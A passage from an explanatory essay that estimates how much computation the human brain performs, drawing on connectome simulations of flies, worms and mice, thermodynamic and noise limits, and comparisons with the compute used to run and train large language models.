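Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had linked one group of taste neurons, named after their receptor Ir94e, to attraction to low salt. In the model they suppressed feeding, though less strongly than bitter sensors did. Experiments on live flies confirmed both results. Activating the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to weak sugar but didn't stop flies from responding to strong sugar, whereas activating bitter sensors did stop them. The model's results also depended on the strengths of the connections. When the researchers shuffled these at random, the sugar sensors drove MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

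The failures suggest what the model is missing. No neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it, so a neuron that works by silencing others has nothing to silence. The model's prediction was also wrong for a cell type called Usnea, which helps start feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cell, so Usnea may depend on neuropeptide signals, which the model leaves out. Most of the tests checked only whether a neuron would respond, and the researchers did not expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate.

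### Simulated flies with bodies

Newer maps cover the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, so a model can follow a signal from the senses to the motor neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one of these maps, keeping the equations and constants of the earlier model. They set criteria for 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and seven passed. Pathways tended to pass if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input synapses.

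One failure occurred at the connection from the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump, to the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, the two cells are linked by an electrical junction, which the map doesn't include. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand in its place. The missing operation takes very little computation.

They then put the network in a simulated body and released it in arenas with a total of 32 odour sources. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of them. When they shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 per cent.

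That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule written by the researchers does the steering. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the body. The network supplies only one number, which sets whether the fly approaches or avoids the smell, and how strongly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the setup and fixed that number at +1. The fly then reached 23.5 odour sources with the intact network, 22.9 with a shuffled one, and 24.8 with one lacking the mushroom body, the region that produces the number. With the rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues noted that their experiments test only what the wiring supplies to the rule. The wiring does produce a strong signal to approach, but the experiment doesn't show that it works out a route.

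Muñoz Arias also used the wiring maps of two flies, one female and one male, to control simulated bodies with muscles and motors. Both flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint, but neither could stand or walk on six legs. In free flight, the body tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Muñoz Arias offers three explanations for the lack of coordinated walking. Synapse counts may be a poor measure of connection strength. The model leaves out most electrical junctions, chemical modulation and learning. The simulated body may also move differently from a real one, since its rotation in free flight halved within about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in real flies. Only the second explanation involves nervous system operations missing from the model.

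Training can produce the missing coordination, but then less of the result can be attributed to the wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a trained controller. Minnick and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a trained decoder linked a worm's connectome to a fly's body, and the body walked like a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report on a simulated fly controlled by an artificial network that was trained partly by imitation. It reproduced the walking and flight of real flies, including rapid turns. Those movements are only part of what a fly does, but reproducing them evidently doesn't require a detailed copy of its neurons.

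### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the original reconstruction left a major gap in the nerve cord along its underside. Later work has filled in much of the detail, but nobody has built a simulation that reproduces the worm's whole range of behaviour.

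A lack of computing power can't be the reason. Dettmers's total implies ten billion operations per second for each human neuron. Even if each worm neuron needed as many, all 302 would need only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 4 per cent of the peak speed of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Modellers could run such a simulation today if they knew what it should include.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm. They held 113 worms still, used light to activate one neuron about every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head by their calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs met their strict standard for a reliable response. In many pairs joined directly by synapses, activating one neuron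 showed no effect on the other.

Because a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, the researchers compared their measurements with a model that followed every route in the wiring. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest, but its predictions of response size had an R² below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every mapped connection to their measurements, agreement improved but was still poor.

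Part of the explanation is signalling outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from the packets that carry them. The wiring predicted these worms' responses better than those of normal worms, though still badly. In normal worms, a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses, activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. These responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through signals outside synapses.

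Some of these signals took effect in less than a second. A program that updated 100 neuropeptides around every human neuron would need 10^14 FLOP/s at one update a second and 10^15 at ten. The faster signalling could therefore double Carlsmith's central estimate, which would still be far below 10^21.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The altered worms crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may not have been working normally. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign, and no fixed model would predict all of that variation. The model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond are common but may also be wrong. More limited simulations have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes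 one that covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling.

### Wrong numbers or missing operations

A model can fail because its parameters are wrong or because it leaves out an operation that the animal's neurons perform, and the difference matters for estimates of the brain's computation. Changing the voltage per synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 millivolts, as Muñoz Arias did for the male fly, can change which neurons fire, but the program still performs the same arithmetic for each spike. Adding neuropeptides or active dendrites to the model requires more arithmetic.

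Wrong parameter values can make a simulated network behave very differently from a real one. When Minnick and colleagues presented an odour to their network, 68 per cent of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body, became active, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. They brought the network close to that range by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

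Errors in the map have a similar effect. In the map they used, each Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synaptic links, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. In the sugar test, with the sugar sensors firing 200 times a second, MN9 fired 93 times a second in Shiu and colleagues' model and 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues', although both models used the same equations for each neuron.

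Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a wiring diagram reveals about neural activity when the properties of the neurons are unknown. They used a "teacher" network to represent the animal and a "student" network to represent the scientist's model. Both had the same wiring, but the student started with different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. It then had to learn to behave like the teacher. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a paper on the same theory, reports that sharing the teacher's wiring was often not enough to make the student's neurons behave like the teacher's, even when the student learned the task.

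The student in this experiment lacked only the right values, so a model's failure to match an animal does not establish that the model needs more operations. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that recording the activity of some of the neurons fixes the problem. The number of recordings needed depends on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not the number of neurons. The same method failed without the connectome.

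Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found unknown values in another way. They built a network of 45,669 simple neurons from the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Neurons of the same type shared their properties, which left 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections. The researchers set these numbers by training the network to detect movement in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They assumed that a network with the right wiring and the right task would end up working like the fly's.

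The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which are known to respond to movement in particular directions. With random values in place of trained ones, the network still got the light and dark preferences right but predicted directions poorly. When it had only the connections between cell types, without those between individual neurons, its predictions were poor even after training.

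The 50 versions also had the ambiguity that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward movement in real flies, but it did so in only some of the versions. In others it preferred downward movement or had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for versions with the correct upward preference, 5.316 for those with a downward preference and 5.357 for those with none. These differences are so small that performance on the task was barely enough to identify the correct solution. Knowing the cell's true preference was enough to rule out the wrong versions and to determine the behaviour of two of the neurons that feed into it.

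The worm is a harder case for the view that only parameters are missing. Randi and colleagues did adjust the strength and sign of every connection to fit their recordings, and the model still did badly. Together with the mutants, this is good evidence that the worm's neurons exchange signals that its wiring diagram leaves out. It is weaker evidence of much extra computation. Even if every worm neuron affected every other one outside synapses, there would be only about 91,000 extra links. Updating each link 1,000 times a second, at ten FLOPs per update, would take less than 10^9 FLOP/s, which a cheap processor can supply.

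### From flies and worms to the human cortex

The fly results are least informative about dendrites. Lappalainen and colleagues modeled most neurons as single points because many cells in the fly's visual area are small enough that their voltage is nearly uniform. They made an exception for CT1, which spans the whole visual area and has electrically isolated parts. They gave it a separate compartment for each of 721 columns in each of two regions, so one cell became more than 1,400 units. Pyramidal cells in the human cortex are also large, and simulations suggest that their branches do some computing of their own, so the success of a point-neuron model on a fly's small cells doesn't show that one would work for them.

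Signalling outside synapses might matter less in people than in worms. Peptides spread by diffusion, which is quick across a worm's head. Randi and colleagues suggest that the larger size of mammalian brains might limit the speed, strength or reach of such signals. However, mammals do use peptide signals, including in the cortex.

Feeding, grooming and escape are also largely innate in flies, while people had to learn most of what they are tested on. Minnick and colleagues added one form of learning by weakening certain synapses when an odour coincided with punishment. After training, their simulated fly turned away from a smell it had approached before. But the researchers supplied the punishment signal themselves, and the change reached the body through the same hand-written rule.

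No comparable test on a human brain is possible yet because nobody has mapped one. The closest data come from mice. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a map of part of the mouse visual cortex that combines wiring and recorded activity for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons from the same region, using measurements of wiring, synapses and individual cells. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor and used only brief recordings of responses to moving stripes. The trained model reproduced typical responses of different cell types and also handled new contrasts and natural scenes.

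This success is the most relevant because it involves mammalian cortex and stimuli the model had not seen in training. But matching the typical behaviour of each cell type is easier than predicting what every neuron will do, and the primary visual cortex handles an early stage of vision. The model does not show how much computation the cortex needs for language or planning.

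## What energy, noise and bandwidth allow

Physics limits what any brain can do, and we can use those limits even though nobody can yet compare a model built from a wiring map with a whole human brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, random molecular motion disturbs its signals, and its axons can carry only a limited number of spikes. Any one of these facts might rule out an estimate of hidden computation, even if we don't know how neurons work.

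### The price of an erased bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Take a memory cell that holds either a 0 or a 1, and reset it to 0 without checking what it held. The cell had two possible states before and has only one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total number of possible microscopic arrangements from shrinking, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by taking in heat. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at kT ln 2 for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain is at about 310 kelvin, which gives:

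1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) also starts from 20 watts but gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. It takes the minimum energy per operation at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm gives this number, so the higher limit is probably a mistake.

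The brain may erase far fewer bits than its energy supply allows. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) sets the upper limit at 3 × 10^21 bits per second, assuming 10 watts. It also calculates that the brain would need to erase only 10^12 bits per second if 10^11 neurons each switched ten times a second and the rest of the network erased nothing. Sandberg got a similar figure from a simulated network that lost about one bit of information about its past state for each spike. If 10^11 neurons each spiked once per second, they would lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires a minimum power of less than a billionth of a watt.

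### From bits to FLOPs

A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases more than one bit. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so the machine loses at least 8 bits unless it keeps a copy of an input. The intermediate steps erase more. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives N log N bits as a realistic loss for N-bit numbers, or 24 bits in this example. Carlsmith cites a comparison of digital multiplier circuits in which the most efficient design erases 8 × N^2 bits, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers.

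The brain's use of ATP suggests another limit on its computation. A molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT of energy, so the brain's 20 watts corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

| Assumed cost of one operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
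|---|---|
| 1 erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 erased bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| 24 erased bits | 3 × 10^20 |
| 1 ATP molecule | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10 ATP molecules | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

These limits assume that the brain spends all 20 watts on computing. By loose estimates, about 40 per cent goes on upkeep, such as making proteins and fats, and much of the rest goes on moving signals. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put the cortex's computation at 0.1 watts and its long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. They count spikes and the release of neurotransmitters as communication. At most, 0.1 watts allows 3 × 10^19 bit erasures per second, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs per second if each FLOP erases 8 bits.

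Computers also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may use 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory.

The line between computation and communication is partly a matter of definition, though. An earlier paper, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), attributed 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy use to communication, compared with about 97 per cent in the later figures for the cortex. If the earlier split held for the whole brain, computation would get 0.4 milliwatts, enough for only about 10^17 erasures per second. But a dendrite that reshapes a signal while passing it along both computes and communicates, and most proposals for hidden computation involve parts of the cell that do both, so the limits based on all 20 watts are safer.

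### Ways around the limit

Even those limits don't strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, and an operation erases nothing if its inputs can be recovered from its output. In theory, a programmer can rebuild any calculation from reversible steps, using moderately more time and memory. For example, a product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so factoring it loses no information and need not erase any bits. A digital computer still has to perform an enormous number of operations to factor a large product, as it did for the 240-digit number RSA-240.

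Analogue processes might also escape a limit based on the energy needed to erase bits. Two electric currents that meet in a wire add up without logic gates. An analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. If the brain relies on such processes, a digital machine might need many FLOPs for each bit that the brain erases.

The gap is greatest when a machine has to copy the physical process. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, 10^43 FLOP/s, is more than 10^21 times the Landauer limit, yet the brain runs on 20 watts. These figures are compatible because molecules don't perform FLOPs. Landauer's principle therefore can't refute the mechanism version of the hidden-computation hypothesis, which concerns how much computation an accurate simulation requires. It counts against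 the performance version only if roughly one FLOP can replace each bit that the brain erases.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that one FLOP would be more than enough. The physicist Jared Kaplan reasoned that computers rarely do anything complicated with a bit before erasing it. Jess Riedel, another physicist, pointed out that the brain has to discard information to be useful. It must reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to a decision, such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. If evolution found useful reversible operations early on, brains may have relied on them from the start.

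The brain is unlikely to compute reversibly, given what is known of its hardware. A reversible computer needs parts that waste almost no energy, and Michael Frank, who works on such machines, has said they would make today's best chips look like chiselled stone tablets. Neurons are large and warm, and they depend on diffusion, which is irreversible. A typical spike in the cortex uses about 6 × 10^10 kT, nearly a hundred billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Levy and Calvert likewise found that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times more energy per bit than the physical ideal.

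But the machinery that assembles proteins comes much closer to the limit, using only about ten times the Landauer minimum for each amino acid it adds. So although spikes are inefficient, other processes in a neuron may not be, and Frank thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, called researchers "basically clueless" about how the brain computes. He still expected the Landauer calculation to overestimate the brain's computation substantially.

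Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim that the whole brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 79 per cent of the best possible efficiency. They built their theory on simulations of small groups of neurons, some with only five or ten cells, which settled into long repeating patterns that might store information. They take the high efficiency as support for the theory, but it depends on their assumption that each FLOP erases 128 bits. At that rate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s would need at least 2.4 watts. If each FLOP erased 8 bits, the minimum power would be sixteen times lower, and the efficiency would drop to about 5 per cent. Nobody has measured how many FLOPs the brain performs or how many bits each one erases.

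### The cost of beating noise

A working computer also needs more energy than Landauer's minimum. At that minimum, heat is as likely to put a bit in the wrong state as the right one, unless the operation takes infinitely long. Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* starts from the extra energy needed for speed and reliability, and argues that the brain is already close to its practical limits.

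Cannell measures energy in electronvolts (one is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). The Landauer minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts, but he estimates that a bit needs 0.1 electronvolts to be somewhat reliable and 1 to be very reliable. His summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* adds that computing elements can't shrink much below a few nanometres. He treats a wire as a chain of these elements, each of which uses energy for every bit that passes. At about ten bits per second, the brain's axons and dendrites would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

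Cannell makes a similar calculation for synapses. A synapse's signal consists of ions crossing a membrane, and heat makes their number fluctuate. Using more ions averages out the noise, but each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many ions. He calculates that one multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 ions or other carriers, at 0.1 electronvolts each. For all the brain's synapses, that comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size.

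If he is right, the brain can do little hidden computation of this kind. At 10,000 electronvolts per operation, even 20 watts would power only about 10^16 operations per second. The noise argument also weakens the idea that neurons gain great computing power because their voltages vary continuously. A voltage could hold a very long number only if there were no noise, and going from 8-bit to 16-bit precision would take about 65,000 times as many ions.

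However, the result depends heavily on the precision, and Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits. At 5 bits, close to what Bartol's group measured, each operation would need about 1/64 as much energy as at 8 bits, and 20 watts would be enough for nearly 10^18 operations per second.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that nothing in physics forces a computer to multiply with noisy ions. It puts Cannell's figure for the energy of an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts. It calculates that a digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less, by counting only the energy needed to erase the 16 input bits. But this omits the energy used between input and output. If a digital multiplier has 3,000 transistors and each uses one electronvolt to switch reliably, the total is 3,000 electronvolts,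 about half of Cannell's figure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a computer must use energy to make every switch reliable or only to erase bits at the end.

Cannell's conclusion and Levy and Calvert's factor of 10^8 can both be right, because they measure the brain's efficiency against different minimums. Levy and Calvert compare a neuron's energy use with the least energy that physics permits for a bit. Cannell takes the length of the brain's wiring and the precision of its synapses as given, and asks how little energy anything could use to run them. A brain could use far more energy than the first minimum and only slightly more than the second. Cannell's approach is less useful for limiting hidden computation because he assumes in advance what the brain computes. His figures show that the known signals of axons and synapses already need an appreciable share of the energy,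 but they don't rule out operations inside a cell that use less energy, at low precision and over short distances.

### Ten bits per second

The brain also has limited bandwidth. Its energy supply keeps the average firing rate near or below one spike per second, and Christiano estimated that each spike carries about 10 bits. At that rate, 10^11 neurons send roughly 10^11 bytes per second over short distances. He estimated that only about 10^9 bytes per second travel long distances across the brain. A V100 chip can move about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory while performing 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 100 FLOPs per byte. A brain with the same ratio of computation to short-distance traffic would perform about 10^13 FLOP/s. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would perform ten billion operations for each byte its neurons exchanged.

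Carlsmith did not check these estimates, and the brain need not share the chip's ratio. Engineers chose that ratio to suit the chip's typical work, and other work can need far more computation per byte. For example, factoring RSA-240 took about 6 × 10^17 processor cycles per byte of the number.

Human behaviour carries even less information, about 10 bits per second by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). A fast typist, for example, may type 120 words a minute, or ten characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The senses, by contrast, gather around 10^9 bits per second.

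Zheng and Meister treat the difference as an unsolved puzzle, not as evidence that the brain hardly computes. They describe it by distinguishing an "outer" brain from an "inner" one. The outer brain handles fast, detailed signals from the senses and to the muscles, which may explain why it has so many neurons. The inner brain works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. They know of no good explanation for why the inner brain needs so many neurons, or why people can think about only one thing at a time.

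Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out the constant and mostly unconscious control of the body, such as the adjustments that keep a person upright. Including it would raise the rate, perhaps by a lot. Zheng and Meister can answer that these adjustments belong to the outer brain, but then 10 bits per second describes only a person's deliberate choices.

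The bandwidth of consciousness, perhaps 40 bits per second or less, doesn't limit how much the brain computes, though Sandberg mentions the view that it is all that counts. A person speaking at 10 bits per second could read out the two prime factors of RSA-240 in 80 seconds, even though finding them took a huge amount of computation. A high rate doesn't imply much computation either, since a cable can carry billions of bits per second without doing any.

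### Which estimates remain

The energy limit most undermines estimates that count molecular events as useful operations. Tuszynski's total of 10^28 operations per second for microtubules is more than a million times what 20 watts could support if each operation erased just one bit. Thagard's estimate for proteins is also too high, both as printed (10^23) and as corrected (10^26). For these figures to be right, nearly all of the operations would have to be reversible, and nobody has shown how a neuron could use so many reversible steps. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures of 10^22 and above could still be right as estimates of what a detailed simulation would need, but they are too high to be counts of irreversible operations in the brain.

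Estimates near 10^21 FLOP/s are borderline. Dettmers's total, the seven-layer network for every neuron and the most densely connected version of the astrocyte model all fit under the limit of 7 × 10^21. But they exceed 9 × 10^20, the limit if each operation erases 8 bits, and are at least 50 times the limit based on ten ATP molecules per FLOP. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and expects even 10^20 to be more than enough. He bases this more on how much energy neurons visibly waste than on Landauer's principle itself.

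The physical limits do little to distinguish between estimates below about 10^19 operations per second. They allow both 10^15 and the 2 × 10^18 needed to simulate every neuron with an Expressive Leaky Memory model. Cannell's figures would rule out the higher estimate if every operation needed 8-bit precision, but much of the computation inside a dendrite may not need it. A brain that computes a thousand times more than the usual estimate could therefore still run on 20 watts, while one that computes a million times more would have to be extraordinarily efficient.

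## The compute of AI systems set beside the brain's

Anyone who knows an AI model's design can count its operations, but the brain's can only be estimated, so the comparison depends mostly on which brain estimate one uses. The comparisons here use three: 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure; 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly what a detailed electrical model of every neuron would take; and 10^21 FLOP/s, Dettmers's total.

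### Running a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To produce a token, it passes numbers through layers of parameters, the weights that it acquired in training. Each parameter in use takes one multiplication and one addition, so:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention

The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters belong to blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A.X K2, a South Korean model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), uses 8 out of 256 experts for each token, and 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters are active.

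Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. About 104 billion are active at a time, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. Leaving out attention, the model needs:

2 × 1.04 × 10^11 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11 FLOPs per token

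Attention is the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones. For each earlier token, a standard layer performs about 4 FLOPs per unit of its width, 2 to compare the two tokens and 2 to carry information from the earlier one to the current one. A.X K2 has 61 layers with a width of 7,168. If its attention is as wide as its layers, attention takes about 1.7 million FLOPs for each earlier token. After 1,000 tokens, that adds 3 per cent to the FLOPs used by the parameters. After about 38,000 tokens it doubles the total, and attention takes more than three times as many FLOPs as the parameters at 128,000 tokens, the length the model was built for.

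Moonshot reduced the compute Kimi needs for attention by replacing some of its attention layers with sparse ones, which use only part of the earlier text. The comparisons below leave out attention, so they suit short texts. For very long texts, the compute needed to run the model could be several times higher.

Calculating a rate in FLOP/s also requires a speed in tokens per second. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts human speed at about 13 tokens per second, a figure cited in the online post *model size scaling in 2023 2031*. That is several times faster than anyone types, so it is closer to a guess about the speed of thought. At that speed, one stream of Kimi's output takes 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

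Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, is a convenient unit of comparison. It performs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and newer chips are a few times faster. Real workloads fall short of the peak. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. With 200,000 chips, each would have to sustain about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. He also estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, all of which the table treats as H100s running at peak speed.

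| | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^18 | Brains at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1/370 | 1/370,000 | 1/370,000,000 |
| One H100 chip | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 500,000 chips | 500,000 | 500 | 1/2 |

On the low estimate of the brain's compute, a single chip can perform as many operations per second as a brain. Kimi's stream of text uses less than a third of 1 per cent of that capacity, and Kimi would have to write about 4,800 tokens per second to use as many operations as the brain. On the high estimate, all of OpenAI's chips together had half the compute of one human brain.

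Memory is also a constraint, because Kimi's weights take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 18 chips. A single stream would use less than a five-thousandth of those chips' peak speed. Companies avoid this waste by running many conversations at once, so the chips can use each block of weights they fetch from memory for every conversation.

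### Why parameters are not synapses

Parameters and synapses are both adjustable connection strengths, so people often compare their numbers. A brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses has 36 to 360 times as many connections as Kimi, but one can infer little from this ratio about how much computation each performs.

One reason is that models of different sizes can use the same amount of compute per token. When A.X K2's developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256, the model gained parameters but kept 33 billion active, so the compute needed to run it stayed about the same. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same text. The larger has 32 billion parameters and the smaller 8.6 billion, but the larger uses only 3.8 billion for each token and so needs less than half as many operations.

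A single parameter may also do what takes the brain many synapses, because parameters are used more often and can be shared. At 13 tokens per second, an active parameter takes part in 13 calculations a second, while the average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second. A server handling 1,000 conversations at once uses the same parameters for all of them, but a synapse can't be used by another brain, or even by another part of the same brain. An image network can apply one small set of weights across a whole picture, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for every part of the visual field.

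In other respects, a synapse may do more than a parameter. It changes from moment to moment with recent activity and throughout life through learning, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. At 16 bits each, Kimi's parameters hold about 4.5 × 10^13 bits. The brain's synapses hold 10 to 100 times as much in total, if each stores the 4.7 bits that Bartol's group estimated. These comparisons don't establish how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse, so a model might need more parameters than the brain has synapses, or far fewer, to match the brain's computation.

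### A training run and a lifetime

In training, the forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per active parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about 4, because it calculates both the change to each weight and the error to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, somewhat more than the rough doubling that Carlsmith allowed for this kind of learning.

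training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The smaller LLM-jp-4 model has 8.59 billion parameters, all active, and its developers trained it on about 10.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 8.59 × 10^9 × 1.05 × 10^13 ≈ 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Companies seldom publish these inputs for their best models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thinks Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions that used more, and works with a figure of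 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

The obvious comparison for training compute is the brain's lifetime compute. A 32-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds. In that time, brains running at 10^15, 10^18 and 10^21 operations per second would perform 10^24, 10^27 and 10^30 operations, respectively.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | At 10^18 | At 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
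| LLM-jp-4, smaller model | 5.4 × 10^23 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Nesov's figure for Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP used a hundred times as much computation as a human life if the low estimate is right, and a ten-thousandth as much if the high one is. The two are equal if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. At any lower rate, the brain uses less computation than the model did, which would suggest that its advantage comes from better methods of learning; at any higher rate, the model used less. Since 10^26 is only a ceiling, a particular model may have used much less, but even 10^25 would be ten lifetimes' worth on the low estimate.

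The two totals cover different work. A person's 10^9 seconds include sleeping, walking and seeing as well as learning, and a brain has no separate training phase. The total for a training run leaves out the experiments that led to it and the earlier models that may have supplied some of its data. A model also has to be trained only once, after which Anthropic can run any number of copies, whereas every surgeon has to learn individually over a lifetime.

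### Whether evolution counts

A language model starts from random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain starts with regions, cell types, learning rules and some reflexes laid out by genes. If evolution did part of the training, the operations a brain performs over a lifetime understate the computation that went into a human adult, and a fair comparison would also count the computation done by evolution.

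Evolution's contribution has to pass through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each). Kimi's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, more than 7,000 times as much. The genome is too small to store the strengths of 10^14 synapses, so it is more like a model's design and training program than its trained weights. Finding a good design may still take a great deal of computation.

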